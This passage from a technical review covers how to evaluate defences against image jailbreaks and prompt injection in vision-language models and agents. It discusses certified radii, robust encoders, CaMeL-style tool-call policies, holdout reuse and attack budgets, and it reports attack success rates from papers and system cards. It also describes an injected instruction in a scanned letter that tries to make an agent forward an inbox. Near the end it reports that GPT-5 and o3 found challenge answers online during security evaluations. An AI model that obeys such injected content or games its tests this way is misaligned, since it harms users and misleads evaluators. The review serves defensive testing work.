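Li and colleagues treat this average as a certified radius. Under their theorem, if a prompt gets a non-toxic answer with the original image, no change to the image smaller than the score can push the judge's non-toxic probability below 0.5. The theorem holds as the number of generated variations approaches infinity, so a score from a finite number is only an estimate, without the error bound that Cohen and colleagues calculate from their votes. The guarantee also concerns the judge's verdict, so it is only as reliable as the judge. The score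 itself depends on which variations the generator produces.

Averaging the scores can also hide a weak prompt. If one prompt has an average score of 1.20 and another 0.02, the overall score is 0.61, but the second prompt may fail after a much smaller change. A guarantee for every prompt seems to require the lowest score rather than the average. A second version of the score measures changes to the text in a continuous space of meanings, so its radius can't be converted into a number of words.

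The score did well in a small test as a quick way to compare models. It took from about half to one-thirtieth as long as the attacks it was compared with, and it works on models that testers can only query.

| Model | Image score | ASR, image attack | Text score | ASR, text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.58 | 42% | 0.21 | 46% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.51 | 50% | 0.16 | 85% |
| LLaVA | 0.24 | 58% | 0.34 | 9% |

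For both kinds of attack, models with higher scores had lower attack success rates. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so this match could be due to chance. The match was also weaker within a single model. LLaVA scored higher on pictures of old people than on pictures of men, yet the attack succeeded more often on the pictures of old people (65% against 52%).

### Hardened encoders are measured, not proved

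Developers of hardened encoders train them to resist attacks rather than trying to prove a limit. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) presents one called Sim-CLIP+. During training, Hossain and Imteaj search for a small pixel change that disrupts the encoder, then adjust the encoder so that its outputs for the changed and original images become more similar. Developers can then put the encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

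The search finds one harmful change per image at each step, and a worse one may exist within the same limit. Hossain and Imteaj measured resistance to three published jailbreaks, two based on optimised pixels and one that combines drawn text with generated pictures. They write that their training works by "effectively obfuscating gradients", which means hiding how each pixel affects the output. They present this as a strength, but Athalye and colleagues broke defences that relied on it.

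Robust CLIP (Schlarmann et al., 2024) shows how much a measured result can depend on the attack. Xia and colleagues tested it in LLaVA-1.5-7B with newer white-box attacks that try to make the model describe a picture as something else. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16/255.

| Encoder | Correct captions, no attack | ASR, M-Attack | ASR, FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 92% | 93% | 94% |
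| Robust CLIP | 85% | 24% | 51% |
| Original CLIP with feature-space smoothing | 92% | 3% | 6% |

Robust CLIP helped against both attacks, but FOA succeeded twice as often as M-Attack. A developer who had tested only M-Attack would have underestimated the risk. Both attacks stay within the same pixel limit, so a certificate for that limit would have covered both.

The last row is also a measurement, even though the method comes with a proof. On a 224 × 224 image, a change of 16/255 to every pixel value has a size of about 24, roughly 90 times the average certified radius for CLIP. The results come from only 100 images and eight noisy copies of each. Robust encoders may well be more useful than certificates with tiny radii, but those encoders need the same adaptive testing as any other defence.

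### Restricting what untrusted content can cause

For agents, a designer can leave the input unrestricted and limit its consequences instead. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes this approach with CaMeL, a system for agents that use tools such as email. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains how CaMeL's parts fit together. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model extracts information from untrusted material, but cannot call tools or give instructions to the first. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.

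Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a scanned letter, and the letter contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The instruction can't change the plan, because the planning model never receives the letter. But the letter could still supply the attacker's address, and the agent would then send the report to the wrong person even though the plan was correct. To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels to decide whether to allow the call. Here, it could block sending a confidential report to an address that came from an untrusted document.

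This guarantees that the agent makes only tool calls that fit the plan and the policy, whatever the letter contains. In the threat model's notation, N(x) can include every possible letter, so a sentence in large black type is no harder to cover than faint pixel noise. The guarantee should hold equally well if the second model is a VLM reading screenshots, because it doesn't depend on that model resisting attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the approach also works when the operator has no access to the model's internals.

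This guarantee depends on the policy and the interpreter. A policy that lets any address receive the report would allow the theft, and one that blocks every address found in a document would stop the agent from doing this task. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of a restricted form of Python for the plans, because some features of the language make a plan difficult to analyse before it runs. This prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow. *CaMeLoT* addresses part of this problem by checking plans in advance with temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events.

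Some tasks also fit the design poorly. An agent navigating an unfamiliar website may have to read each page before deciding what to do next. If the page can influence that choice, the plan no longer depends on the user's request alone.

The extracted information can be false even if the policy is perfect. A hidden instruction could make the second model report the wrong date or price, and the agent would use that value wherever the policy allows. If the user asks only for a summary, the attacker can try to make it false or abusive without triggering a forbidden tool call.

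CaMeL does not address jailbreaks either. It treats the user's request as trusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A VLM that explains how to make a weapon does harm through its answer, without calling any tool that a policy could block.

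## Organising validation before attacks are known

Running these tests in the wrong order can spoil them. For example, a developer who sees the withheld attacks before settling on a detector's threshold can no longer use them to test the detector against unknown attacks. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends that developers of the most capable models first state what their safeguards must achieve, then list the planned safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and finally decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

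The procedure below adds precautions against attacks that are still unknown and applies them to an invented example. A company wants to put a detector in front of a VLM that answers questions about users' pictures. The detector uses the VLM's internal states to flag image jailbreaks, and its developers have trained it on jailbreaks that use text drawn in the image or small pixel changes.

1. Write down the claim, the threat model and the pass marks. Otherwise the company can settle on whatever claim the results happen to support. Here, the attacker may submit any image with up to 500 words of text, knows how the detector works but not its weights, and may make 200 attempts per harmful request. The company claims that such an attacker will get harmful help on fewer than 10% of requests.
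2. Fix the design, including the threshold, the VLM version and the system prompt, because a result applies only to the version tested. Until then, the developers can freely use known attacks to check the reason the detector should work.
3. Have a separate team keep the withheld attacks and the harmless test data. Developers who can see either may tune the detector to them without meaning to. The keepers include harmless inputs that look like attacks, such as recipes drawn as flowcharts and posters warning against crime.
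4. Limit how often the developers can test against this material, since they learn something about it from every result.
5. Have people who did not build the detector attack it, and state their budget. A failed attack means little to readers who don't know how hard the attackers tried.
6. Publish the failures, including those of earlier versions. If the company reports only the version that passed, nobody can tell whether it tested one version or twenty. It can hold back working attack images until it has repaired the fault.
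7. Re-test when a new attack family appears or when the company changes the VLM, because either can invalidate the old result.

The company might set these pass marks:

| Test | Size | Pass mark | What a pass supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless inputs | 3,000 | At most 20 flagged | False positive rate below 1% |
| Each withheld family | 200 attacks that work on the undefended VLM | At most 12 missed | Miss rate below 10% on attacks from the same source |
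| Adaptive attack | 100 harmful requests, up to 200 attempts each | At most 4 requests get harmful help | ASR per request below 9% for these attackers |

The last column assumes that the inputs are independent random samples from a larger collection. The size of the test also affects how often a good detector fails. The keepers could show a false positive rate below 1% with 300 harmless inputs if the detector flagged none of them. But a detector with a true rate of 0.5% would fail that test 78% of the time, compared with about 8% for the larger test.

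### How repeated use wears out a secret test set

If the developers keep changing the detector and asking for another test each time it fails on a withheld attack family, they will eventually fit it to the test set without ever seeing the data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem on data in which the attributes had no real relationship to the labels. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels assigned at random, and set half of them aside for testing, as a holdout. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout, and combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier.

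No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new data of this kind. Yet the measured accuracy on the holdout was over 63%, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

Their remedy, a program called Thresholdout, gives the analyst no direct access to the holdout. For each question the analyst asks, it compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the results rarely differ. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a stricter version that gives only yes-or-no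 answers.

Another argument by Dwork and colleagues leads to a simple rule for the keepers. After k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, so the developers can have arrived at no more than 2ᵏ different next versions. If an unfit version has a probability β of passing a fresh test by luck, the probability that the next version is unfit and passes by luck is at most

$$2^k\beta.$$

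For β = 0.1%, this limit is 3.2% after five answers and 51% after nine. The keepers can make it much lower by retiring the test set after the first pass. Each version is then tested only if all earlier ones failed, so there is only one possible history at each stage. The chance that any of ten unfit versions passes by luck is at most 10 × 0.1%, or 1%.

An unfit detector has up to a 5% chance of reaching each pass mark in the example. The company might therefore allow two tests per set, which limits the chance of a lucky pass to 10%. The keepers must tell the developers only "pass" or "fail", because showing them a single missed image would reveal far more. If the developers need examples for a repair, these become training data and the keepers have to replace the whole family.

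### How many failed attempts are enough?

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 attempts all fail, a tester can bound the success rate at about 1%. But an attacker can often keep trying, and even at a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To show that this chance is at most 5%, a tester would need to bound the success rate below about 0.005% per attempt, which takes some 58,000 attempts without a success.

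Real attack attempts are seldom independent. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested prompt injections that tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program. On average, the injections succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% of the time within 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. Some tasks were evidently much harder for the attacker than others, and repeating the same injection helped less on those.

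The assumption fails in the other direction when an attacker learns between attempts. Each reply can help them improve the next attack, so the probability of success rises and early failures are no longer a guide to later attempts. If the probability starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 73%, compared with 5% if it stays at 0.1%.

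The tester can deal with this by counting the attacker's whole campaign against one request as a single trial. If 300 independent campaigns of 200 attempts all fail, the success rate per campaign is below about 1% for attackers of that kind. That takes 60,000 attempts, and the campaigns are independent only if the attackers don't carry lessons from one request to the next. In the company's adaptive test, the same people attack all 100 requests, so the 9% limit in the table is probably too optimistic. The company could reduce the problem by hiring several teams that don't communicate and reporting each team's results separately.

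### Stating the attacker's budget

*RATION* (2026), which proposes a defence that controls what AI agents may access, gives an example of a stated attack budget. Its adaptive test uses one fixed attack designed with knowledge of the defence and two that improve with feedback. These two may run the agent up to 200 times per task and stop at the first success. After each run, the attacker receives a record of the agent's actions and the defence's interventions. The paper notes that the defences it compares with RATION did not face attacks adapted to them, so their results may look too good.

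Besides the number of attempts, the company in the example should report the rest of the attackers' budget: their working time, their computing costs, and whether they could see the detector's score. An attacker who sees the score can tell which of two failed attempts came closer.

AI agents now do much of this work. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods at white-box jailbreaking and prompt injection. The paper proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports that, with one attempt per case, attacks found by an AI agent succeeded on 47.0% of cases withheld from the search, compared with 32.8% for the best existing search method.

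OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, people had succeeded in every shared scenario and automated search in only 69%. Automated attackers have clearly improved, but it would be risky for OpenAI to drop human testers because of one comparison that it ran on its own attacker.

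Automated tests can be cheap. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, ran automated jailbreaks against two Anthropic models and had a panel of judges confirm the successes. The strongest attack succeeded on 11.5% of harmful requests with Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.1% with Claude Fable 5. AI4I says it found the harmful answers "automatically and cheaply". In the example, the full budget of 20,000 attempts would cost at most $1,000 at an invented price of 5 cents per attempt, including the judge. Checking the apparent successes by hand and paying skilled attackers would probably cost much more.

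### Testing the speed of repair

Even a careful company will eventually face an attack that its detector misses. The harm then depends partly on how long the repair takes. If attackers use a new jailbreak 500 times a day and it works 40% of the time, they get 1,400 harmful answers if the repair takes a week and 200 if it takes a day. The company can measure its repair speed before it knows what the attack will be.

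In their position paper *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) define what a defence that can recover should achieve. They give jailbreaks of VLMs as one application. Let δ_k be the error the defender accepts on known attacks, and δ_u the larger error they accept on a new one. When a new attack appears at time t′, the defence must meet four conditions:

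- its error on earlier attacks stays at or below δ_k
- its error once the new attack is included is at most δ_u
- within a short time Δt, the updated defence brings that error down to δ_k
- its error on unaltered inputs stays below a fixed limit throughout.

Dai and colleagues also explain why this is difficult. The defender may have only a few examples of the new attack and no reliable labels for them. Training on the new attack may make the model less resistant to older ones. An attacker who knows that the defence learns from incoming inputs can poison it by sending misleading ones. The paper contains no experiments on recovery, but two studies of text jailbreaks give some idea of what is possible.

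*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a defence recovers after its developer has seen only a few successful attacks. The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each protected by a classifier that checks the input. In the best of five repair methods, they used another language model to generate up to 1,000 variations for each strategy, then fine-tuned the classifier on these and on harmless requests. They adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

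With one example of each strategy, this repair cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on modified versions that the classifier had not seen. An attack that had succeeded half the time would then succeed about 0.2% of the time in the first case and 3.2% in the second. Without the generated variations, the average success rate after the repair was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of variations.

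These results depend on the company being able to recognise a harmful answer after the VLM has given it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid repair is unsuitable as the only protection if a single answer could cause serious harm. They also note that attackers who know the repair method may find ways around it.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied slower change, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They estimated the timing of most jailbreaks from votes on a website where people shared them. For a detector trained on the first month, the share of jailbreaks missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

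The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no human labels after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this lowered the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, about the same result as retraining with correct labels. Retraining this way worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most of the new ones correctly. When the researchers started with only one week of labelled data, the retrained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

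Self-labelling fails when an attack is completely new, because the detector labels it harmless and then learns from the mistake. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of automated attack that were absent from their data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, while a second system caught 51% and 79%. When a model gives a harmful answer, the second system replaces the harmful part of the request with each of ten other harmful requests and checks whether the same wording gets the model to answer those too. It is less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks, so it is better suited to finding examples for people to examine than to blocking requests. Piet and colleagues did not test either system against attackers who were trying to evade it.

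There is less evidence on repair for image jailbreaks. Hua and colleagues' detectors for VLMs needed only five to ten examples to learn to detect a multi-turn attack they had mostly missed, but that attack did not work through images. Nian and colleagues' detector, JailDAM, updates its list of unsafe concepts during use, but this does not show how quickly a company could recover from a new image attack. The safety training with ARMS-Bench described earlier is closer to a test of repair, and it worked far better against a fixed image attack than against an adaptive attacker.

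The company can run a drill with one of its withheld families. The keepers release five examples, mixed with a few mislabelled inputs to simulate poisoning, and time how long the company takes to get a new version ready to deploy. They then test this version on 200 other attacks from the family, on modified versions of them, on the older attacks and on fresh harmless inputs. The pass mark could be a repair within two days that meets the limits in the table. Dai and colleagues point out that a defence may adapt more easily to attacks in one order than in another, so the company should repeat the drill with several families in different orders, though each drill uses up a family.

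The drill does not measure how long the company would take to notice a new attack. To find out, the keepers could secretly send a few attacks through the company's ordinary monitoring and record when someone reports them.

### How institutes and developers test now

Official guidance already covers much of this procedure. UK AISI asks developers to name the attackers they have in mind and state their assumptions. It also recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess it, and that developers plan "maintenance safeguards" to keep protection working over time. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

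CAISI's agent tests combine adaptive attacks with withheld tasks. Working with UK AISI, CAISI developed new prompt injections for agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a random selection of user tasks, and then tested them on other tasks. The new injections succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. They also worked in three other simulated environments. Withholding tasks from the attackers shows whether an attack is general, and defences can be tested in the same way by withholding attacks from their developers.

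Public competitions provide far more attackers than a company could employ. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model, although some models resisted much better than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. Those who keep withheld tests could therefore use attacks that succeeded against resistant models as demanding test cases.

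*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on this competition, reports that the organisers gave the models random names that differed for each participant, so that people would not all choose the same famous target. They also removed exact duplicates of an attack before calculating success rates. Slightly reworded copies would still count separately, so the 250,000 attempts amount to far fewer than 250,000 independent trials.

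According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers held the competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeated rounds help with re-testing because participants can bring attacks that did not exist in the previous round.

Other competitions have included images. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with a category for visual jailbreaks, whose organisers add participants' attacks to open benchmarks. Anyone who wants to keep some of those attacks secret has to withhold them before publication. The ATLAS Challenge 2025 concentrated on jailbreaks that combine images and text. According to *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), it covered 12 categories of risk and used both open and black-box models. The organisers introduced some models only in later phases, which rewarded attacks that transfer to models the participants had not practised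 on.

Developers report their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. For VLMs, the most relevant results concern agents that operate a computer through its screen, because these agents usually work from screenshots. VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates for prompt injection against such an agent:

| Agent and safeguards | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
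|---|---|---|
| Screen-operating agent, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Screen-operating agent, with safeguards | – | 57.1% |
| Coding agent, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% |

If each attempt were independent and had a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. A company that extrapolated from the 17.8% figure on that assumption would therefore have greatly overestimated the success rate after eight attempts, and one that published only that figure would have hidden most of the risk. The difference between the two agents also shows why a result for one use of a model should not be applied to another.

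Later results are much better. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no successful injections against browser agents in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3%. On a general prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These rates do not show how much of the remaining risk comes from images and how much from text.

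Developers' tests are hard to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings with an adaptive attacker, then paid outsiders to find faults in a one-week bug bounty. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reported one setting and only known attacks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, where 1 is best, compared with 0.998 for an earlier model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few direct injections succeeded, but that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Readers can't tell which model is safer from a score of 0.963 on known attacks and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts.

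### Cost, leaks and false assurance

A small developer may not be able to afford three thousand harmless inputs, several unpublished attack families, a team of skilled attackers, and new material after every repair. It can save money by running the cheap tests first, since a detector that fails on harmless inputs doesn't need an expensive adaptive attack. Several developers could also share one team of keepers. A developer that still cannot afford a test can make a narrower claim, such as claiming only that the detector stops the drawn-text attacks it was tested on.

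Withheld attacks can also leak through the keepers' own tests, because a company that hosts its detector can record every image it receives. Models with internet access may also find the answers online. When CAISI examined records of models attempting 40 security challenges, it found that GPT-5 had done this in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. To reduce these risks, the keepers can run the frozen detector offline on their own computers and mark each attack family as used once anyone outside the team has seen it. A shared set needs even more care, since every developer who tests against it learns something about it.

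Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the withheld attacks were any good. The company can address this by letting an independent reviewer inspect the attacks and by publishing them after it retires the set.

The most serious objection is that people may trust a detector too much because it passed. OpenAI warned in an addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), made six days after publication, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning concerns tests of the model's own alignment, but it applies equally to tests of a detector against attacks. A company also has an incentive to choose easy pass marks or weak attackers.

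That incentive remains when the marks are written down first, but a reviewer can then reject them before the results are known. UK AISI recommends that developers share their full justification with third parties for criticism and, where possible, publish a version with sensitive details removed. The company can also state the limits clearly when it reports its result: "Two outside teams made up to 200 attempts on each of 100 requests and obtained harmful help on three. This applies to version 4 of the detector and to attacks known in December 2026."
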